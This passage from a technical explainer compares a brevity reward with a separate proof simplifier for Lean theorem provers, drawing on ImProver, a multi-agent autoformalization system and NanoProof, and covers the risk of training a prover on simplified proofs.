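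This approach can put correctness strictly ahead of style, which a gated reward generally can't guarantee for a limited prover. When ImProver chooses among several candidates, it ranks any correct proof above any incorrect one and uses the metric only to choose among correct ones. It chooses after Lean has checked the candidates, so it doesn't have to risk a chance of success for an uncertain gain in style. If every candidate fails, it keeps the original proof.

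Using a separate simplifier also leaves the prover's training unchanged. The prover keeps whatever styles it needs for hard theorems, and the developer can change the measure of quality without retraining the prover. A simplifier can also follow written instructions, which helps when a goal is easier to describe than to score. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a simplifying agent is told to make Lean files clear and general enough for mathlib. For instance, it should prefer to lay out a chain of equations step by step, because this shows the structure of the proof. It must not change what a proof proves, and it must check for errors after every edit.

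The main disadvantage of a simplifier is the extra work. Gu and colleagues' strongest results took eight rounds and 2,432 candidates per theorem. Their system shortened PutnamBench proofs by 57 percent on average, compared with 88 percent for MiniF2F proofs, which were shorter to begin with. A simplifier also can't help when the prover runs out of tokens or time before it completes a proof. A brevity bonus might help in those cases, if the prover learns from easier theorems to write proofs that fit within the limits.

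The separation ends when simplified proofs are used to train the prover. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that builds proofs by search and removes redundant tactics from both its final output and the proofs it saves for training. The algorithm tries deleting each step in turn, keeps the deletion if the remaining proof is still valid, and starts again after every successful deletion, because one deletion can make another possible.

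This mild kind of pruning would leave the structured proof in the running example intact if `linarith` needs both `h1` and `h2`. A simplifier that rewrites proofs freely could replace that proof with the one-line call, and a prover trained on enough such replacements would learn to write one-line calls. Its success on harder theorems could then fall for the same reason as under a brevity bonus, even though its own reward didn't depend on length. A developer who trains the prover on simplified proofs can guard against this by keeping some of the originals in the training data and testing the prover on hard theorems after each round.
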